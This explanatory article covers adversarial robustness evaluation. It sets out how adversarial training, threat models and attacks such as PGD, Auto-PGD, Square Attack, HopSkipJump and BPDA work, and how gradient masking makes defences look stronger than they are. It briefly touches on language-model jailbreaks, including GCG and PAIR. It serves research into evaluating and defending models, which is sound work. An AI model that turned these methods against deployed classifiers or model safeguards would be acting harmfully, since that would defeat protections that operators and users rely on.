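# Does adversarial training hold against both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks?

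## What is being claimed when a defence is called robust?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct or permitted outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. An input altered in this way, within stated limits, is an adversarial example. In adversarial training, the best-known defence, the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to handle them correctly. Researchers then test the model by attacking it. Gradient-based attacks use the derivatives of the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is, to find the input changes that do the most harm. Gradient-free attacks use only the model's outputs, for instance by trying random changes and keeping the ones that help. Some defences withstand gradient-based attacks but not gradient-free ones, and whether that counts as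 a failure depends on what their developers claimed.

### Two adversarial examples

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attacked GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with a change too small to see. They moved every value in the image up or down, according to the sign of the gradient, by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet had labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption to the reprinted images in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists.

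One explanation for adversarial examples starts from a single linear unit, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of *n* inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. The total change therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input still shifts by only ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the sum. Researchers still do not fully understand why deep networks are so vulnerable, but this calculation shows why high-dimensional inputs help an attacker.

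Language models can also be misled by added text. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, asked DeepSeek V3 for the probability of at least 10 heads in 12 flips of a fair coin, given that the first two flips are heads. The model correctly answered 7/128, but when they added a sentence about how much cats sleep, it answered 7/32. The same sentence left the error rate of a stronger model, DeepSeek R1, about the same. When they tried three such additions and counted a question as failed if any of them worked, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%. Newer models are still vulnerable. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, trained a model of 4 billion parameters to write misleading hints, which cut the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models on mathematics by roughly 4 to 5 points.

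With language models, the worry is more often that they will produce forbidden output. A jailbreak is a text input that bypasses a model's safeguards and gets it to produce harmful content.

### What the attacker may change

The definition needs the words "within stated limits" because a large enough change to an input can change the correct answer. If a photograph of a panda is replaced with one of a gibbon, a classifier should stop answering "panda". The same problem arises with text. Rajeev and colleagues checked by hand the altered questions that had defeated DeepSeek R1 and found that only 60% still meant the same as the originals. For the rest, a different answer need not be a mistake.

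For images, researchers deal with this by fixing a perturbation set, the set of changes an attacker may make. Usually the changed image must stay within a "ball", which contains every image within a certain distance of the original. How distance is measured determines what kind of change counts as small. Each 32-by-32 colour image in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. The table compares shifting every value slightly with changing one value drastically.

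| Distance | What it measures | All 3,072 values shift by 8/255 | One value moves from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | the largest change to any single value | 0.031 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance: the square root of the summed squares | 1.74 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of all the changes, ignoring sign | 96.4 | 1 |

An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, the most common choice, includes the faint overall shift and excludes the single drastic change. An ℓ2 ball of radius 1 does the opposite. An ℓ1 ball favours concentrated changes even more strongly, since the attacker can use the whole budget on a few values but can change many values only slightly.

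The radius also has an upper limit. At an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this to dismiss an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7, since that accuracy was impossible and the attack used to measure it must have been too weak.

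Nobody thinks real attackers confine themselves to such balls. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the setting "highly limited" but defend it, arguing that a model that fails inside a small ball will almost certainly also fail under realistic conditions. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the same setting as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade.

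Language models have no agreed equivalent. Rando and colleagues attribute this to a difference in what counts as a failure. With images, the right answer depends on the input, so the attacker has to leave the input recognisable. A harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so there is no natural reason to keep the prompt close to an original, and researchers usually let the attacker write anything.

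### Threat models

A threat model specifies the perturbation set and the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. The goal may be to cause any wrong label or a particular one. For a malware detector, the only error of interest may be classifying a malicious program as harmless.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker can see the model's weights, to black-box access, where the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Access doesn't determine the search method, since an attacker who has the weights can still use a gradient-free attack. Evaluators often do this to check their gradient-based results. With either kind of access, Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle.

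Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. Stating one also protects the defender from irrelevant refutations. If a team claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of size up to 1.5, an adversarial example built under a different distance measure is useful knowledge about the model, but it does not break the defence, because the claim did not cover it. For the same reason, scores from different threat models do not belong in one ranking. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems such as robots, notes that an attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed) for planted backdoors measures a different risk from a rate for stickers that confuse a camera.

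### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Early adversarial training was simple. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with a loss that gave equal weight to clean images and to images altered by their one-step gradient attack. The network's error rate on such altered images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. That is a result about one attack. Mądry and colleagues wanted a training goal that would cover every allowed change, and wrote it as

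$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, and *D* is the distribution the images come from. The model's weights are θ, the loss is *L*, and δ is one perturbation from the perturbation set *S*.

The formula's inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding, with the weights held fixed, the allowed change to an image that makes the loss as large as possible. The expectation averages that worst loss over images. The outer minimisation is the defender's problem of choosing weights that make this average small. The worst changes are usually different once the weights change, so training has to alternate between searching for adversarial examples against the current model and updating the weights on them.

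If the loss is small at the worst change in *S*, it is small at every change in *S*, whether the attacker finds that change using gradients, random guessing or luck.

That guarantee depends on the true maximum, which nobody can compute for a network of useful size. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small gradient steps while staying inside the ball. On CIFAR-10, they used seven steps per image in training. To see how much this search might miss, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The losses it reached were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

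This is decent evidence about gradient-based search, but only indirect evidence about other kinds of search. The experiment samples the changes in *S* that gradients lead to, while the formula covers all of them.

### Why a reported score is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that no attack tried has broken. It is an upper bound on the quantity of interest, the share of inputs for which no adversarial example exists in the perturbation set. Further attacks can only bring the measured figure down towards that share.

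The measured robustness of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model depended on the attack. The model correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images, 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent, and 45.8% under twenty steps. The weights and the perturbation set were the same each time. Each robust score is a valid measurement of accuracy against that attack, but the model's true robust accuracy on those images is at most 45.8%.

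Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the gap a name. They define the adversarial risk as the average loss at the worst input in the neighbourhood *N*ε(*x*) of each test input,

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{x'\in N_\epsilon(x)} \ell(m_\theta(x'),y)\Big]$$

where *m*θ is the model and ℓ the loss on one input. This is the quantity Mądry and colleagues minimise, in different notation. An evaluator has only some particular attack *f*, which takes an input and returns an altered one, and so measures a surrogate:

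$$\hat{L}(\theta,f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(m_\theta(f(\theta,x,y)),y)\big]$$

The surrogate risk, *L̂*, cannot exceed the true risk, *L*, because the supremum in the true risk covers every candidate input, including the one the attack chooses. The difference, *L* − *L̂*, is the model's obscurity to that attack. When the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, published robust accuracy is 1 − *L̂*.

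Suppose a model has adversarial examples for 60 of 100 test inputs, including any it misclassifies without perturbation. Its true risk is 0.60, and its true robust accuracy is 40%. If an attack finds only 20 of the 60, the surrogate risk is 0.20 and the reported robust accuracy is 80%, which is calculated correctly but is twice the true value. The model's obscurity to the attack is the difference between the two risks, 0.40.

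In practice the 60 is unknown, so nobody can calculate the 0.40, but a better attack can give a lower bound. If a second attack breaks 50 of the same inputs, true robust accuracy is at most 50% and the obscurity to the first attack is at least 0.30. This bound is below 0.40 because the second attack still misses ten vulnerable inputs.

The bound holds only if every counted success is genuine, which is easy to check with a labelled image. With language models, a measured attack success rate should instead be a lower bound on the true vulnerability, but evaluators often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues note that many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. A measured rate can therefore be too high as well as too low.

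### One word, three claims

A paper that calls its defence robust may mean that the defence resists the attacks it was tested against. That claim can be true but nearly worthless. Defensive distillation, an early defence, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) then introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. The earlier measurements were still correct, but they applied only to the earlier attacks.

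The min-max formula is meant to support a stronger claim, that the model resists every attack within one perturbation set. A single adversarial example counts against this claim, whether or not the attacker used gradients to find it, but only if it lies inside the set.

A universality claim, that the defence resists attacks in general, is stronger still. It allows the attacker to rotate the image, switch to a different distance metric or do something no one has listed. Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences meant to be generally robust from adversarial training, which aims to be robust under one specific threat model, and they ask for broader tests when authors claim more.

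In the worked example, 80% is correct for the one attack but twice the true figure for the perturbation set. It doesn't support any claim about attacks in general, since even the 40 sound inputs might be misclassified after a change outside the ball.

Authors easily switch between these meanings. In the abstract of their preprint, Mądry and colleagues offer a guarantee that "would protect against any adversary". The abstract of the conference version, *Towards deep learning models resistant to adversarial attacks* (2018), has "a well-defined class of adversaries" instead. Their formula can support only the second wording. Elsewhere they define the class by method, as all attackers who rely on gradients. That is narrower than everything in *S*, so gradient-free attacks need a separate argument.

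The two larger claims are easier to refute than to prove. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, finds the same asymmetry throughout computer security, where observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. One adversarial example refutes a claim of robustness on one input. Breaking 21 of 100 inputs refutes a claim of 80% robustness on those inputs. Proving the claim requires a formal proof that covers the whole set, however many attacks have failed.

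A failed attack is still evidence of robustness, but how much depends on the attack. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the flaw, so a million trials without a failure are almost no evidence that it is absent. Uesato and colleagues usefully ask of every evaluation whether the attack would have found adversarial examples if any existed. A faulty attack program can miss them just as a weak attack method can, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that robustness claims based on flawed tools may be invalid.

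Claims of robustness warrant suspicion. Attacks designed for a specific defence have defeated more than 50 defences published at leading conferences, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). The paper predicts fewer such refutations for language models, because attacking them takes so many more resources that many outside researchers will lack the means or incentive to try. If so, a language-model defence may remain unbroken only because nobody has seriously attacked it.

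## How do gradient-based and gradient-free attacks search?

What we can learn about a model from a failed attack depends on how the attack searches, because no attack can try more than a tiny fraction of the allowed changes to an image with 150,000 values. Gradient-based attacks choose which changes to try using backpropagation, which is also used in training. One backward pass through the network gives the slope of the loss with respect to every input value. Gradient-free attacks run the model on altered inputs and compare the outputs.

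### From one gradient step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which turned the panda into a gibbon, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓ*L* lists how fast the loss rises as each input value increases. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the step by treating the loss as a linear function near *x*. An attacker raises a linear function the most within an ℓ∞ ball by moving every input value by the full ε in whichever direction increases the function, so only the sign of each gradient entry matters. For a linear classifier such as logistic regression, no other allowed change raises the loss more.

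Random shifts are far weaker than aligned ones. If each shift has a random sign, most of the shifts cancel in a linear unit's sum, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. With 150,000 inputs, that total is nearly 400 times smaller than the total from aligned shifts. Training on random shifts also protected a network less against FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network trained on images with random shifts of ±ε still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 17.9% after training on FGSM images.

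FGSM's purpose is speed, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, and one long step can go wrong when the loss curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any point outside the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. In an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, for example, Π moves a value that is 9/255 from the original back to 8/255 from it. The search usually starts at a random point in the ball, and the attacker can repeat it from other points. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times and found that the end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, so PGD had reached many separate local maxima with nearly the same loss.

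The result still depends on α. Large steps jump over peaks, and small ones may never get far from the start. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, also found that the loss levels off after a few iterations at most fixed step sizes, so the number of iterations says little about an attack's strength. Their variant, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size as it goes. With a budget of 100 steps, it works as follows:

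1. Start with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the ball.
2. At each step, compute the ordinary PGD update, move three-quarters of the way towards it, and add a quarter of the previous move. This carry-over is called momentum.
3. Check progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Halve it also if the best loss has not improved since the last check and that check left the step size alone.
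4. After each halving, restart from the point with the highest loss so far.

Auto-PGD explores the ball with large early steps, then refines the best point with smaller ones. Croce and Hein compared it with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 defended models. With the ordinary training loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but the average gain was small. It left an average robust accuracy of 54.0%, compared with 54.8% for the PGD version that most often did best. When they also replaced the loss function, Auto-PGD's average fell to 48.5%.

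### Why the loss function matters

An image classifier gives each class *i* a raw score, or logit, *zᵢ*, and converts the logits into probabilities, *pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*). The usual training loss is cross-entropy, −log *p_y*, where *y* is the correct class. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the model is almost certain of the correct class, *p_y* is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every coefficient in this sum is also nearly 0. Computer arithmetic can then round the whole gradient to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

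Suppose a model with three classes outputs logits of 4, 2 and 1, and the first class is correct. The probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Multiplying all the model's logits by 100 doesn't change its decision on any image, so its adversarial examples stay the same. But the second class's probability drops to about exp(−200), which rounds to zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic. The computed cross-entropy gradient is then zero, although the model is no more robust.

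One remedy is to work with the logits directly. The Carlini–Wagner loss is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, which is positive exactly when the model is wrong. In the example it is −2, or −200 after the multiplication. Its gradient does not vanish just because the model is confident, but it still depends on the scale of the logits, so extreme rescaling could in principle hide it too. Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss removes that dependence:

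$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\text{largest wrong logit}-\text{correct logit}}{\text{largest logit}-\text{third-largest logit}}$$

Rescaling the logits multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number. In the example, the loss is (2 − 4)/(4 − 1) = −2/3 before and after rescaling.

One defended CIFAR-10 model classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly. Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to 79.7% with the cross-entropy loss, and to 44.5% with the DLR loss and five restarts. Almost all entries of the cross-entropy gradient were zero, and PGD with cross-entropy became much more effective once Croce and Hein divided the model's logits by a constant.

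They also wrote a targeted version of the loss, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class, and ran it for each of the nine most likely wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the targeted version was stronger than the untargeted one for 35 of 36 models. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model to 44.3%, compared with a published figure of 47.0% under attack. This small difference fits Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better than PGD on such models. For some other defences, the published figure was more than 30 percentage points too high.

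The fast adaptive boundary (FAB) attack, introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019), looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. It uses neither a loss function nor a step size. At each step, FAB uses the gradients of the logits to approximate the decision boundary, where the model's label changes, as a plane. It finds the points on that plane nearest to the current image and to the original, then moves to a weighted average of these two points, going slightly past the plane. Once the label changes, it goes a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there. Rescaling the logits doesn't affect the result. Because FAB finds a distance for each image, a single run estimates robust accuracy at every radius.

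### Searching with scores alone

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a general optimisation method from 1992, estimates slopes by trial. Uesato and colleagues used it to attack image classifiers. Let *f* be the correct logit minus the largest wrong one, which the attacker wants to push below zero. SPSA draws a random vector *vᵢ* whose entries are all +1 or −1, and runs the model a short distance δ to either side of the current image:

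$$g_i = \frac{f(x+\delta v_i)-f(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\,v_i,\qquad x \leftarrow \Pi\Big(x-\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\Big)$$

If *f* is roughly linear over that distance, each entry of *gᵢ* equals the true slope for that input value plus the slopes for all the other values with random signs. Averaging over many directions cancels these other slopes. With 150,000 input values, there are so many slopes to cancel that the average needs thousands of directions.

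Uesato and colleagues tested how the number of directions SPSA averages per step affects its success against an undefended ImageNet network that was 75% accurate. With up to 300 steps and a perturbation limit of 2/255, the attack reduced accuracy to 29% with 256 directions, 2% with 2,048 and 0% with 8,192. Their main experiments used 8,192 directions for up to 100 steps. Each direction takes two runs of the model, so an attack could use up to about 1.6 million runs per image, though many succeeded in fewer than ten steps.

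*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) tries random changes instead of estimating gradients. Its ℓ∞ version starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in each stripe up or down by ε at random. It then repeatedly picks a random square in the image and sets every pixel inside it to +ε or −ε from the original, with one sign per colour. It keeps the change only if this shrinks the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes. The squares start at 5% of the image's area, about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224-by-224 image, and shrink on a fixed schedule.

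The shape suits the target. Convolutional networks process an image through small square filters, and a solid square of altered pixels fills more of those filters completely than the same number of scattered pixels. In a test on one ImageNet network, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares and 339 with scattered pixels. (A query is one run of the target model.)

Against three undefended ImageNet networks with ε = 0.05, Square Attack needed between 31 and 197 queries on average when it succeeded. For one network the median was one query, so the initial stripes alone were usually enough. Robust models take far more queries. Square Attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to 88.25%, almost matching the best white-box result of 88.13%. But Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed it 50 runs of 20,000 queries, or up to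 a million per image.

### Searching with only the label

Many deployed systems return only a label, which stays the same until the image crosses the decision boundary, so small changes to an image usually have no visible effect. Decision-based attacks therefore start on the far side of the boundary. Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, begins with an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise. It takes a small random step that keeps the same distance from the original photograph, then a small step towards the photograph. If the correct label returns, it undoes the move. It thus follows a random walk along the boundary that gradually approaches the original. The attack adjusts the size of the random steps so that about half of them stay on the wrong side, which indicates that the boundary is roughly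 flat at that scale.

Brendel and colleagues found that Boundary Attack's final changes to images were about as small as those from good gradient-based attacks, but it needed much more computation. On one ImageNet network, it used about 1.2 million forward passes per image. The Carlini–Wagner attack used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, and DeepFool, a simpler predecessor of FAB, used 7 forward and 37 backward. Boundary Attack needs far fewer passes if the attacker only wants a change too small to notice. It also worked on two commercial Clarifai models that recognise brands and celebrities, although most of the changes were larger than on ImageNet networks.

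Boundary Attack learns little from the steps it rejects. HopSkipJump, from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses the rejected steps as well. It first finds a point *x*ₜ on the boundary by binary search, repeatedly halving the interval between the original and an image the model gets wrong. It then tries *B* random directions, *u*₁ to *u_B*, around that point and computes

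$$\hat{g}=\frac{\phi(x_t+\delta u_1)\,u_1+\dots+\phi(x_t+\delta u_B)\,u_B}{B}$$

where φ is +1 if the model is wrong at the trial point and −1 if it is right. Directions that lead further into the wrong region count positively, and those that lead back count negatively, so their average points approximately straight across the boundary. The estimate works only near the boundary, because elsewhere every trial gives the same answer. HopSkipJump takes a step in the estimated direction, halving its length until the model is wrong at the new point, and repeats the binary search from there.

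Against undefended CIFAR-10 networks, HopSkipJump got roughly 70% of its adversarial examples to within 8/255 of the original image after 1,000 queries, while Boundary Attack needed 20,000. Targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label, took several times as many queries. The number of queries matters in practice because services limit requests. Chen and colleagues cite a limit of 1,800 requests a minute for Google's image service at the time. At that rate, 1,000 queries take about half a minute and 1.2 million take 11 hours.

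Label-only attacks have since come to need even fewer queries, so the million-query figure for Boundary Attack is a poor guide to current ones. *Back in Black* (Mahmood, Mahmood and colleagues, 2021), a survey of black-box attacks, reports that one label-only attack, SurFree, needs 500 queries or fewer. *ADBA* (2024) reports a newer method that outperformed four leading label-only attacks on six ImageNet models while using few queries.

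| Attack | What it uses from the target | Reported cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | gradient of the loss | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| PGD, Auto-PGD | gradient of the loss | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per step, often 20 to 100 steps |
| FAB | gradients of the logits | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass per step |
| SPSA | scores | fewer than 32,768 queries on undefended CIFAR-10 |
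| Square Attack | scores | 31 to 197 queries on average on undefended ImageNet |
| HopSkipJump | label | about 1,000 to 25,000 queries, depending on how small the change must be |
| Boundary Attack | label | about 1.2 million queries on undefended ImageNet |

The query counts for Square Attack and Boundary Attack are not directly comparable. Square Attack stops at the first adversarial example it finds inside a fixed ball around the original input, whereas Boundary Attack's count includes the queries used to shrink the perturbation until it stops getting smaller.

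### Access and search method are different things

A gradient-free attack can be run in a white-box setting, as when an evaluator who has a model's weights runs Square Attack on it. Researchers nevertheless often use "gradient-free" and "black-box" interchangeably.

Transfer attacks are the most confusing case because they search with gradients, but those of a substitute model rather than the target. The attacker has no access to the target's weights, so they train the substitute, often on labels obtained by querying the target. They run PGD or another gradient-based attack on it and submit the results to the target, hoping that both models make the same mistakes. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless count transfer among "zero order" attacks, meaning those without gradient feedback, and Chen and colleagues class it as decision-based. Both labels describe what the attacker gets from the target,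 which obscures the fact that a transfer attack, unlike Square Attack or HopSkipJump, never searches the target for weaknesses.

A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness. Uesato and colleagues tested a defence that cleans each image with a second network before classifying it. The defended system kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet against adversarial examples transferred from the undefended classifier, but its accuracy fell to 0% when they ran PGD on the whole system, including the cleaning network.

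Attackers trained by reinforcement learning cause a similar confusion. Here the attacker is itself a model, with weights φ, that proposes an altered input *x*′ with probability π_φ(*x*′). The target processes the input, and its output determines a reward *R*, which is high if the attack worked. A standard policy-gradient method then updates the attacker using

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(x')\big]$$

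Training uses the derivative with respect to the attacker's own weights and needs only the number *R* from the target, so the attack is gradient-free with respect to the target. Attacks on language models differ in the same way. GCG uses the target's gradients to choose replacement words or word fragments, whereas PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the prompt in response to the target's answers.

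### What each kind of search can miss

The great advantage of a gradient is how little computation it takes. A single backward pass gives 150,000 slopes that SPSA could estimate only roughly with thousands of queries. But a gradient describes the loss at only one point, and the loss can be quite different a short distance away.

Suppose that the loss along some direction rises like a staircase, with steps 0.1 wide and 0.1 high. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the edges, so PGD has no direction to follow. Comparing the loss 0.1 to the left and 0.1 to the right gives a slope of 1, which is the staircase's overall slope. Or suppose that the loss is *x* + 0.01 sin(1000*x*), a steady climb with a fine ripple. Its exact slope varies between −9 and 11, and at nearly half of all points it is negative, so PGD moves in the direction that lowers the loss overall. The same comparison always gives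 a slope between 0.9 and 1.1.

Wide comparisons also return zero on a plateau wider than the distance they span, and Brendel and colleagues note that randomness inside a model makes slopes hard to estimate. Gradient-free attacks can therefore differ greatly from one another. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested several on an MNIST model trained with a defence called clean logit pairing. One run of PGD left 62.4% accuracy. Bandits, which estimates slopes from scores, left 33.3%, and Square Attack left 6.1%. With 10,000 restarts, PGD left 4.1%, so gradients led to the adversarial examples from some starting points, but not from most.

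Flat scores don't affect label-only attacks, which never use them. Defensive distillation, an early defence that seemed to cut attack success to 0.5%, makes the model's probabilities so extreme that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. Brendel and colleagues found that FGSM failed completely on distilled networks. The label-only Boundary Attack still succeeded, with changes about 8% larger than on ordinary networks for MNIST and about 50% larger for CIFAR-10. It can also be used when the attacker's goal has no gradient, such as causing a particular error in a transcribed sentence.

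Where gradients are informative, though, gradient-free attacks are usually weaker for the same effort. In 2020, Croce and Hein tested Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model using Square Attack with 5,000 queries per image. The model kept 53.1% accuracy, compared with 44.3% under Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss. Using Square Attack alone would therefore have overstated the model's robustness by at least 8.8 percentage points. On MNIST, however, Square Attack matched or beat every gradient-based attack they tried on all nine models.

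Adversarial training needs new adversarial examples at every step, and Uesato and colleagues judge gradient-free methods too slow to supply them because they are orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based ones. Developers of image classifiers therefore train mainly against PGD and similar gradient-based attacks, so a gradient-free test measures how well the model resists a kind of search that wasn't used in its training.

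## Why can gradient-based attacks fail when adversarial examples exist?

A gradient-based attack uses the gradient of the loss to find input changes that increase the loss. If that gradient is zero, random or misleading, the attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist well within its perturbation limit. Researchers call this condition gradient masking. It makes adversarial examples harder to find with gradients but doesn't make the model more robust.

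Athalye and colleagues use a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for masking that a defence's design causes, for example by rounding inputs. Networks without such a design feature can also learn to mask their gradients during adversarial training.

### A classifier with no slope

Suppose a classifier takes a number *x* and computes the score floor(10*x*)/10, which rounds *x* down to the nearest tenth. It answers "B" if the score is at least 0.5 and "A" otherwise. The input is 0.42, the correct answer is "A", and the attacker may shift the input by up to 0.1 in either direction, so the allowed values run from 0.32 to 0.52. The values from 0.50 to 0.52 are adversarial examples, and they make up 10% of the interval.

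PGD can't move from 0.42 because the score is 0.4 there and at every nearby point, so the gradient is zero. Random restarts help only if one happens to start at an adversarial point. But 20 random guesses will probably find an adversarial example. Each has a 10% chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

The gradient attack also works with a small change. The attacker includes the rounding step when computing the score but ignores it when computing the gradient, as if the score were *x*. The slope is then 1, so the attacker raises *x* by the full 0.1, to 0.52, and the real classifier outputs "B".

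In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) attacked a published defence called SABRE. One version of SABRE rounded every CIFAR-10 pixel to the nearest tenth. Its developers had written a supposedly differentiable rounding function, but a bug gave it a negative slope almost everywhere, so gradient-based attacks moved away from the adversarial examples. Treating the rounding as the identity on the backward pass raised the attack success rate to 100% on a model that Carlini had trained with the developers' code.

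Blind guessing worked in the toy case only because there was one input. Suppose the classifier instead averages the rounded values of *n* inputs, all starting at 0.42, and still answers "B" when the average reaches 0.5. Since no input can go above 0.52, no rounded value can exceed 0.5, so the answer changes only if every input reaches 0.50.

| Number of inputs | Share of allowed changes that are adversarial | Chance that 20 random guesses succeed |
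|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 88% |
| 2 | 1% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 2 in a billion |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | 1 in 10³⁰⁷² | practically zero |

The repaired gradient attack still needs only one step, regardless of the number of inputs. Gradient-free attacks can also succeed if they use the score. An attacker could change one input at a time to a random allowed value and keep the change whenever the average rises. This takes about ten tries per input, or roughly 31,000 queries for a CIFAR-10 image. SPSA would also succeed if the points it compares were far enough apart to span one of the jumps in the score.

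This example is extreme because the adversarial examples are all in one corner of the allowed region. But the problem is general, because the computation needed for exhaustive search can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, as Uesato and colleagues note. A failed random search on an image is therefore very weak evidence that no adversarial examples exist.

### How defences spoil gradients, and how attackers repair them

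Athalye and colleagues call gradients "shattered" when they are missing or incorrect, usually because the defense includes a non-differentiable step such as rounding. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient through this step is zero.

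The repair from the toy case is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards and replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function on the way back. If the defence *g* merely cleans up an image before a classifier *f* sees it, then *g*(*x*) is close to *x* and the identity function is a good enough replacement:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

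For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp in the backward pass and kept the real defence in the forward pass. The approximate gradients are slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. When they used the smooth replacement in the forward pass too, the attack became many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against another defence.

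The developers of thermometer encoding designed a gradient-based attack for it, which left a CIFAR-10 model with 50% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031 (about 8/255). BPDA reduced accuracy to 1% at half that radius and 0% at the full radius. When the developers combined the encoding with adversarial training, they reported 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used in training, which never exposed the model to the stronger adversarial examples that BPDA finds.

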